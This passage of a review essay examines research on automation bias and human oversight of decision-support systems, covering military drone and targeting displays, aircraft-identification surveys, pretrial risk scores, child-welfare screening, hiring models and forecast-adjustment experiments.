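| 3 | The outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | 70% chance that he is still there, based partly on an old report |

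An operator doesn't always need all three. In a hurry, she may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The Army researchers didn't expect transparency to make people trust a system more, since trust should fall if a display shows that the software is unreliable. They expected more information to increase workload, though the system could offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

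They also borrowed two terms from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell signals from noise. A hit is accepting right advice, and a correct rejection is rejecting wrong advice. In the error formula's notation, the hit rate is 1 − *u* and the correct rejection rate is 1 − *f*.

### Assigning unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of the model. People ran missions with several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a plan and a second choice. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because of something outside its data, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. People performed better as transparency increased, and neither their workload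 nor their response time rose.

The cause of the agent's mistakes may have made them easier to catch. A participant who knows the commander's intent can see from a display of what the agent considered that the intent is missing. An analyst who relies on the same stale report as the model has no such advantage.

Other experiments with the Army model examined the effects of showing uncertainty to operators. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that transparency raised trust up to a point, but adding information about uncertainty didn't raise it further.

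Researchers in Australia, including Loft, Tatasciore and Gegoff, have since run a series of experiments with a similar task. In one, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The weights of these factors varied (for example, 80%, 10% and 10%), and conditions such as rain could change the figures. A recommender named one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle.

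With low transparency, participants saw how the recommender had assessed the importance of the three qualities. With high transparency, they also saw which conditions it took into account and their predicted effects on both vehicles. High transparency made participants faster and more accurate, and they reported less workload and more trust. The high-transparency display did some of their arithmetic. It also let them compare the recommended option with the alternative, a comparison Fok and Weld had expected to help.

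About half of the participants also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This information made no overall difference. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, and took longer. In a 2006 study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, displaying the system's confidence in its advice about icing reduced automation bias, but pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

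### When better accuracy can do more harm

Average accuracy can rise even when people accept more wrong advice. According to the 2024 paper, transparency in two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues mainly helped people accept correct advice. It did less to help them reject wrong advice and made them more inclined to agree with the recommender in general. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

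Signal detection theory separates the inclination to agree from the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which it calls sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(1 − u) − z(f)

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose a new display has the following effect on 1,000 recommendations, of which 750 are right.

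| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 92% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 48% |
| Sensitivity | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| Errors | 250 | 180 |
| Harm if following wrong advice is ten times worse | 1,150 | 1,260 |

With the new display, operators follow 120 pieces of wrong advice instead of 100, and total harm increases under the weights that suit target nominations. The display would still look better in a study that reported only sensitivity and the number of errors, because sensitivity rises and errors fall by more than a quarter. Anyone who buys a display for such a system should therefore ask for the correct rejection rate as well as the average accuracy.

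Whether transparency improves that rate may depend on how reliable the system is. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the recommender was. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable recommender but not from the more reliable one. The researchers suspected that people using the more reliable one had not looked closely enough at the extra information. This is discouraging because armed forces will want to use the more reliable kind.

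A transparent display can also lead people to do fewer other checks. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people could verify advice with a calculator if they accepted a financial penalty. Those with the more transparent display verified less and were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable when the answer depends on figures already on the screen. But an analyst who skips another drone pass because the display looks thorough may miss the evidence that the building is now a bakery.

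Meta-analyses of such results have not settled whether transparency helps. The 2024 paper cites Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without added time or workload. In a separate meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't prove that transparency has no effect, because an average over different displays and tasks can hide the ones that help.

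### Drone alerts explained by a dashboard or a chatbot

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same explanations, whereas the vehicle experiments varied how much the display showed. The alerts concerned cyberattacks on drone networks, such as fake signals or floods of traffic that block communication. The 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, each reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event. The software's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six. The researchers included wrong verdicts with high confidence and correct verdicts with low confidence, so that nobody could succeed by following the confidence figure.

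One group saw only the software's verdict. A second group had a dashboard that showed which features had counted most, how each feature generally affected the verdict, and what would have to change to get a different verdict. This group could also alter the data and see what happened. The third group questioned a language model, Llama 3.1, which ran the same analyses and summarised the results in ordinary sentences.

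| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software, all alerts | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final answer, all alerts | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the right answer, when the person was wrong at first and the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept the right answer, when the person was right at first and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both explanations improved accuracy, but the software alone would have scored 70%, and neither group did much better than that. The chatbot users rated their explanations slightly higher for usefulness and other qualities, yet they were the least likely to keep a correct answer when the software was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without inspecting the data. The last row of the table is based on few cases, because each person saw only six wrong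 verdicts and the row excludes those the person had also misjudged at first.

If each alert had only two possible answers, the first two rows are enough to estimate how often people followed wrong verdicts:

f = 1/2 + (agreement − accuracy) / (2(1 − a))

With *a* at 0.70, this implies that people followed 70% of wrong verdicts with the verdict alone, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the chatbot. It also implies that they rejected about 24% of right verdicts without an explanation and 7% with either kind. The dashboard's advantage would then come entirely from people accepting more right verdicts. If rejecting a right verdict did one unit of harm and following a wrong one did ten, 1,000 alerts would produce about 2,270 units with the verdict alone, 2,150 with the dashboard and 2,450 with the chatbot.

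These estimates are rough because each group had only 19 people, and an unchanged *f* fits the dashboard's drop from 57% to 29% in the last row only if the groups' first answers differed. They still show how a chatbot could raise accuracy by nine points yet be the worst choice where following wrong advice is the more harmful error.

### Telling people how well tested a source is

Operators may know something about how a system was tested even if they don't know how it produced a particular output. Horowitz and Kahn examined how people use such information in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, each person saw ten more for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or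 completely hidden.

After most pictures, participants received an identification from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. They randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

People switched their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, describing it as well tested increased switching by about 1.7 percentage points. Greater difficulty increased switching by 3.5 points, and each additional correct answer in practice reduced it by 1.1 points. The description had more effect on people who already trusted AI than on those who didn't.

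Switching also varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate rose from 20% among people with the least background to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

The curve alone doesn't show who decided better, because changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The evidence on accuracy covers only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

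### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the share of identification trials in which people switched.

| Source of the advice | Cadets | Matched public |
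|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Still in testing | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| AI | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Human analyst | 0.061 | 0.111 |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, while members of the public switched at about the same rate under either description. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made little difference in either group. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates: cadets switched in 14% of 2,072 trials and the public in 23% of 6,254. The contrast between the groups is therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

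To study mistakes, Kahn and colleagues analyzed only trials with AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. A separate analysis covered 870 trials from both groups in which the AI was wrong. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice score, cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3% of these trials and the public in 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%) don't overlap.

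Even these rates omit some final mistakes because they count only changed answers. For example, they exclude a cadet who misidentified an aircraft, received the same wrong answer from the AI, and kept it.

The figures for algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of correct advice, are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the 516 cadet trials and 45.1% of the 1,592 public trials. If the AI was right in half the cadet trials, the cadets rejected its correct advice 89% of the time (229 of 258 trials), which is implausible given that they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help.

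The count more likely includes cadets who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. The paper defines following advice as switching to match it, but these cadets had no need to switch. The number of trials supports this explanation. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials if those in which the AI agreed with the cadet were kept. The study therefore provides useful evidence on following wrong advice but little on rejecting correct advice, and its published rates can't be combined into a total error rate.

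Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence for training, although the researchers didn't train anyone or test the same cadets before and after a course. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways: they were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and did much better on the practice pictures. The public got 52% of those right, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The difference between the groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice score, but that score was based on five pictures, which makes it a crude measure of skill.

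The public sample also dates from 2022, three years before the cadet survey. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Their argument is more convincing for the identification task than for attitudes to AI advice, which may have changed as people began using chatbots.

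Participants learned how much testing a source had undergone, but not which wing shape had led to its answer, so the study provides no direct evidence about explanations of individual outputs. The correctness of the advice was also random, so the well-tested source was no more reliable than the other. Cadets had good reason to give it more weight, but doing so couldn't make their answers more accurate on average. Outside an experiment, such a label would be valuable only if the system had been tested in conditions like those in which it is used.

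### Time pressure and higher stakes

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* tested the vehicle task with a limit of 12 seconds for some decisions, instead of the usual 25. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Transparency still improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter limit. A ministry that buys a more transparent display to speed up targeting could therefore lose some or all of the gain in accuracy by giving its analysts less time.

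Raising the stakes can make people more careful. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, when missions carried a greater financial risk, people verified the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they also reported more workload. This fits the maze experiments, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. In an online experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered them a bonus of £1.50, and told the other that it was life-threatening and offered them £4.50. The second group took longer but followed more of the AI's wrong advice and was no more accurate overall.

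Loft and colleagues' participants could verify the advice with a calculator, so extra effort could help them. Johnson's participants had instructions on the symptoms but still had to judge ambiguous pictures. This difference may explain the results. Johnson suggests that when people can't confirm their own judgment, pressure may lead them to defer to the AI. The researchers also raised the stakes differently, with Loft and colleagues varying the risk from one decision to the next and Johnson setting one level for the whole task.

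### Workload and training

A more transparent display can add to the workload of an operator who has other tasks to do. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators, who performed several tasks at once on a computer while software estimated their workload and took over some of the work. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and reasons, or opaque. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose when to hand over a task or the software took it over automatically.

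Transparent displays increased the aviators' workload and made them less efficient at multitasking and monitoring. The aviators understood the situation better with opaque displays. They also maintained a better understanding during handovers when they controlled the timing, and this control improved their trust in the software and how they relied on it.

The students in the vehicle experiments reported less workload with a transparent display. They had one decision on the screen, and the display did part of the calculation. The aviators had to read the additional information on top of their other tasks. The Army study didn't measure how often anyone accepted right or wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether transparency increased overreliance. It does suggest that a display that helps students with a single task may not help professionals who are handling several.

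Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more information when operators need it or ask for it. This might reduce the burden on operators, but they don't necessarily know when they need an explanation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

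Telling people to be careful isn't enough either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, when the system detected that participants trusted it too much or too little, it told them to take their time and check the display. This general warning gave them no specific fact to check and didn't improve their accuracy, whereas a more transparent display did.

The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from longer training, but they can't establish one. Cadets learn about AI and military decisions over several years, while the feedback in the vehicle experiment was a short instruction. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". An army could test whether such training works by giving a course to some units before others and comparing how they respond to known mistakes placed in a test.

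### Why combat staffs may behave differently

The undergraduates in the 2024 vehicle experiment averaged about 20 years old and took part for course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars. An experienced targeting officer might notice mistakes the students would miss, but experience can also make a familiar system seem safer than it is. Neither the cadets' advantage over the public nor the aviators' difficulties with transparent displays shows which effect would be stronger in a combat staff.

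The vehicle task also has a correct answer that people can calculate from the information on the screen. A display that improves their arithmetic about fuel and travel time might not help them much in noticing a stale report or planted evidence.

Experimental systems also make many mistakes, because researchers need enough mistakes to measure. The recommender in the vehicle task was wrong about 50 times in 200 missions. A system that is right 99% of the time would make about two mistakes in 200 decisions. Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems, so experiments with error-prone systems may overstate how well operators would catch rare mistakes.

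The researchers who ran the vehicle experiments also designed what the display showed about the recommender. In a fielded system, a language model might write this explanation itself and omit something that influenced its answer. An operator who had learned in a simulator to rely on clear and complete reasons could be badly prepared for an explanation that left something out but still seemed clear.

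Finally, the participants made their decisions alone. In a headquarters, one analyst may pass a nomination to another, who passes it to a commander, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained officer who followed such a procedure would accept wrong advice even if she showed no automation bias when tested alone. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this in experiments with whole teams.

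## Evidence from courts, welfare offices and other public agencies

Officials in courts and welfare offices usually have more time than targeting staff. A caseworker who doubts a fraud flag can phone the employer the next day, while an analyst who hesitates over a vehicle may lose it within a minute. Officials also see hundreds of similar cases, which gives them a chance to learn where a system goes wrong. They answer to managers and courts, which may make them more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

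Many decisions in courts and other public agencies depend on predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether an arrested man will miss his court date. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks where someone could find out the answer, such as medical diagnosis, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about people. If that pattern carries over to public agencies, officials may be more likely than targeting staff to reject good advice.

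### Permits, police work and hiring

In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues asked participants to grant or refuse 30 Dutch applications for asylum and residence permits. Participants worked without advice, with a machine-learning model's suggestion and stated certainty, or with a suggestion from written rules that they could read and trace back to the applicant's data. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

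| | No advice | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Everyone | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

A participant who accepted every suggestion would have got only 15 right, so people must have rejected many wrong suggestions. With the readable rules, they made 4.2 mistakes on average. Some of those mistakes may have come from rejecting right suggestions, so people followed at most 28% of the wrong ones, compared with at most 36% with the machine-learning model. Janssen and colleagues conclude that the rules made mistakes easier to catch. But the averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so the rules may also have helped by making people more willing to accept right ones.

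Experience made a bigger difference than either kind of advice. Experienced people without advice did better than inexperienced people with the readable rules. Participants counted as experienced if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit. Most participants were master's students, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough officials. The result suggests that people judge advice better when they know the procedure it concerns, but it is weak evidence of how years of deciding such applications affect an officer's judgment.

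In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing and varied whether the recommendations came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. The explanations did not affect their trust.

An officer who follows advice only when he already agrees with it isn't overreliant, but on a yes-or-no question he makes the same decisions, and the same mistakes, as he would have made alone, perhaps with more confidence. Selten and colleagues see a potential benefit, because such officers can correct faulty recommendations, but also a serious limit on how far a fair system can correct human bias.

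Officials sometimes follow advice that fits what they already believe about a person or group and reject advice that doesn't. This tendency, called selective adherence, is more harmful when the belief is a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined it alongside automation bias in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions. Overrides can be biased in the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in imprisonment.

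The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well someone would perform as an employee or a borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models.

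The on-screen explanation was simple, with plus and minus signs for each characteristic. In one example, a man received two pluses for his gender and a woman received two minuses. The researchers also warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as often as they followed the fair model.

Participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Still, the advice shifted their choices. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic model led them to favour men and put Italians at a disadvantage.

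Participants earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, so following the generic model was usually a good way to earn more. By that standard it wasn't a mistake, but it harmed the women and Italians who lost out. In interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Although they could see what the model was doing, they didn't know what their employer expected them to do about it. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

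Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. Their statistical analysis only partly supports this, because participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one. The finding that a visible bias didn't deter people is better supported. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". These findings come from personnel managers and bankers, not public officials, but a welfare office also needs to tell its staff when to overrule a score.

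### When the decision hides the outcome

A court can see whether an arrested man returns for his court date only if he is released. If the judge sets bail that he can't pay, nobody learns whether he would have returned. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects fraud inquiries, and it makes the error rates in the formula (1 − a)·f + a·u impossible to calculate directly.

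A randomised trial can get round part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of error at a bail hearing. A judge can release someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Let *M* be the share of all arrested people who make up the first group, *C* the share who get cash bail, and *r* the unknown share who would commit a crime if released. Of those would-be offenders, the judge gave cash bail to *r* − *M*. Everyone else who got cash bail got it needlessly:

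needless bail = C − (r − M)

If chance decides in which cases the judge sees a risk score, *r* should be the same in both groups apart from random variation. It therefore drops out when researchers subtract one group from the other:

change in needless bail = change in C + change in M

change in all errors = change in C + 2 × (change in M)

This lets researchers learn whether the score reduced errors without knowing how many errors the judge made. The subtraction is valid only if the score affects people solely through the judge's decision. It would not be valid if, for example, a judge told a man that he had been scored as dangerous and he behaved differently as a result.

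### A trial of pretrial risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation for or against cash bail, and the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout.

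The assessment is a readable model. It adds up weighted points for nine factors, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. This trial should therefore have been a good test of whether readable advice, shown with its inputs, is enough to improve decisions.

The judge's decisions moved slightly towards the recommendations, with disagreement falling from 30.1% of cases without the printout to 24.5% with it. The judge was much more willing to reject a harsh recommendation than a lenient one.

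| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Released people for whom it recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Demanded cash bail when it recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The change did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. In the preliminary data of Imai and colleagues, the judge released people who later committed a new crime in 22.4% of the cases without a printout and 21.3% of those with one. The share given cash bail rose from 25.2% to 25.6%. By the formula, total errors fell by just under two percentage points, with a margin of error of plus or minus about seven points on these raw counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for differences between the arrested people, and found no significant improvement for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes.

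These preliminary results cover 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, which may be too few to detect a modest benefit. The design may also understate the effect, because a judge who reads the printout in half of all cases could learn which parts of a criminal record earn points and apply that knowledge to the other half. The trial can't isolate the value of the explanation, because no judge received a recommendation without the inputs.

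The judge did improve on the software. Ben-Michael and colleagues couldn't observe what would have happened if the assessment had made every decision, so they calculated the best and worst possible results. Even in the best case, the assessment would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable overall if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as a release followed by a missed hearing. The assessment alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio of the two harms they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

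One likely reason is that the judge had information the assessment lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes details from the defence about the person's job and family. The best rule the researchers found for when to show the judge the assessment was to show it only when all three scores indicated high risk. This would reduce the error rate for new crimes by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

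"Needless" has a narrow meaning here. Cash bail doesn't always lead to jail, since some people pay it and go home. As with the loan officer's two identical borrowers, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the judge reasoned badly.

### Child-welfare screeners who received wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions that no ethics board would allow in an experiment. Since August 2016, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses hundreds of items from public records to estimate the risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

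For some time, the system calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often recording a zero for families that had a history. Most of the scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and recalculated scores.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Marked "mandatory" | 66% |
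| Marked "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, other cases | about 30% |

The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, more closely than the scores they were shown. The investigations that followed support their judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others.

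The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with a correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges that found a different pattern. When clerical mistakes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but accepted ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Both groups may have been more alert to the mistake they thought was worse.

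The screeners may have relied on what they knew, without spotting that any scores were wrong. Someone who never looked at the score and judged each call well would also agree more with the correct score than with a faulty one. The screeners didn't ignore the tool altogether. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a "mandatory" label, up from 58%. Yet they investigated about the same proportion of those calls whatever score the screen showed, which looks more like independent judgment than detecting faults.

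The study also measures mistakes in the score, not in the final decision. A family with a correct score of 16 might well need a visit. If a screener closes a call, no social worker goes to the house, so the county may never learn that a child there was in danger.

The tool showed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of inputs might have revealed the fault, since a screener could have noticed a zero beside a family she knew well. But they think it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, making them more likely to overlook a child at risk. They attribute the good results partly to the screeners' access to those records and partly to their experience of deciding calls before the score existed, which screeners hired later wouldn't have.

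### Whether human oversight legitimises flawed tools

Governments often respond to concerns about decision algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that the vast majority of evidence suggests people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also argues that because these policies assume people can, they create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the resulting harm. For example, an agency can buy a tool it hasn't properly tested, cite an official's approval of each decision as a safeguard, and let that official take the blame when a decision is wrong.

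If Green is read as an argument for removing the official, the best reply comes from Allegheny County and Dane County. Officials in both places often departed from the software's recommendations, and often for the better. Under full automation, investigators would have gone to every family wrongly labeled "mandatory," and many more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily.

But it doesn't refute his claim that the protection is unreliable. The screeners still investigated 57% of the families the system had wrongly marked "mandatory", though some may have needed a visit anyway. They also worked in good conditions, with the original records open and the authority to disagree. The participants in the hiring and lending trial had a clear explanation but no outside evidence and no guidance on when to overrule the model, and they gave little protection against discrimination.

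The Allegheny case even supports part of his second objection. The screeners made up for many wrong scores, but there is no sign that they realized the software was faulty, and it kept producing bad scores. A manager who saw only the final decisions might have concluded that everything was working.

None of these studies tests whether oversight rules lead agencies to buy worse tools or make vendors less careful. Green's account of the incentives is plausible, but testing it requires evidence from procurement rather than from experiments on officials. In the meantime, an agency can avoid the problem he describes by treating an official's review as an extra safeguard. It should test the tool as if nobody would catch its mistakes, and count how many the official catches.

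### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Gaudeul and colleagues list the Dutch childcare-benefits affair among the scandals that show how automated systems can lead to discriminatory outcomes. In that affair, an automated system influenced whose benefits the authorities suspended and investigated. Amnesty International called its 2021 report on the affair *Xenophobic machines*.

If a model adds points for foreign nationality but shows a caseworker only "high risk", without explanation, she has no reason to connect the score with nationality. Her experience may also mislead her, because if she mainly investigates the families the model flags, she will find most of the irregular paperwork among them and the model will look right.

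A faithful list of the factors behind a flag would show the caseworker that nationality was one of them. Judging by the hiring and lending trial, that probably wouldn't be enough to change her decisions. She would also need instructions to disregard nationality and a manager who didn't penalise her for clearing flagged claims. Without them, the explanation would mostly create a record that she knew nationality had been used.

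The parent could make better use of an explanation, provided it was specific, because she knows far more about her own childcare than the caseworker does. She can't respond to a label like "high risk", but if the letter says that the March nursery invoice is missing, she can send it. If it says that her nationality raised the score, she has strong grounds for a complaint. But if the office suspends payment first and explains later, she may be behind on the rent before the letter arrives. She also can't tell from her own file whether the office treats other families differently.

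An auditor could find out whether nationality affects the model's flags by running thousands of past applications through it twice, changing only the nationality, and counting how many flags appear or disappear. The auditor would need access to the system and the power to have it changed or withdrawn, and an explanation on the caseworker's screen provides neither. Even a fair model with perfect explanations would not protect families from a rule that stops benefits on suspicion, because the model would still flag some innocent parents, and their benefits would stop before anyone had read the explanation.

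## Whether adjusting the system reduces mistakes

An auditor who finds that nationality raises a family's score can protect later families only if someone changes the model. Suppose an employer files wages late for 400 workers who also claim benefits, and the system wrongly flags them all. If caseworkers catch 60% of these errors, they still suspend 160 payments. A manager who knows this employer files late every March could have the system wait for the missing payroll before it scores those workers, and none would lose a payment.

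Operators and their managers often know local facts that the developer couldn't have put into the model. An intelligence officer may know that families in one village share phones, and could tell the system to give phone locations less weight there. People may also be more willing to follow good advice when they have some control over it.

But changing a setting also spreads the user's mistakes. If the manager is wrong about the employer, and the double payments in April come from undeclared second jobs, the system will miss those jobs in every file, whereas a caseworker with the same false belief would misjudge only her own claims.

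### Forecasts that people could modify

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence on whether control makes people more willing to use a model. Participants predicted real American high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then offered most of them a choice between its forecasts and their own. Participants earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

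| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| First study: none | 32% |
| First study: any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| First study: up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Second study: none | 47% |
| Second study: up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second study: up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second study: up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816. In both, people who could modify the model made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it.

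A third study, with 818 participants, tested whether people would stick with the model after seeing it make mistakes. Participants made ten forecasts under a rule the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
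| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. People chose their own method, so the other differences may partly reflect which people chose each method. However, everyone offered limited changes also did better, as a group, than everyone offered unlimited changes.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where the benefit came from. If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 70% use the model with limited changes, the error falls to 19.9. If everyone used the unchanged model, it would be 18.2. Control helped almost entirely because it led more people to use a model that was more accurate than they were, rather than because their changes improved it. An agency that can require its staff to use such a model would gain little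 by letting them adjust it.

Dietvorst and colleagues note that tight limits on adjustments might not help when people have information the model lacks. They cite earlier research in which forecasters with such information sometimes improved an algorithm's forecasts by making large adjustments. Their own participants had no extra information.

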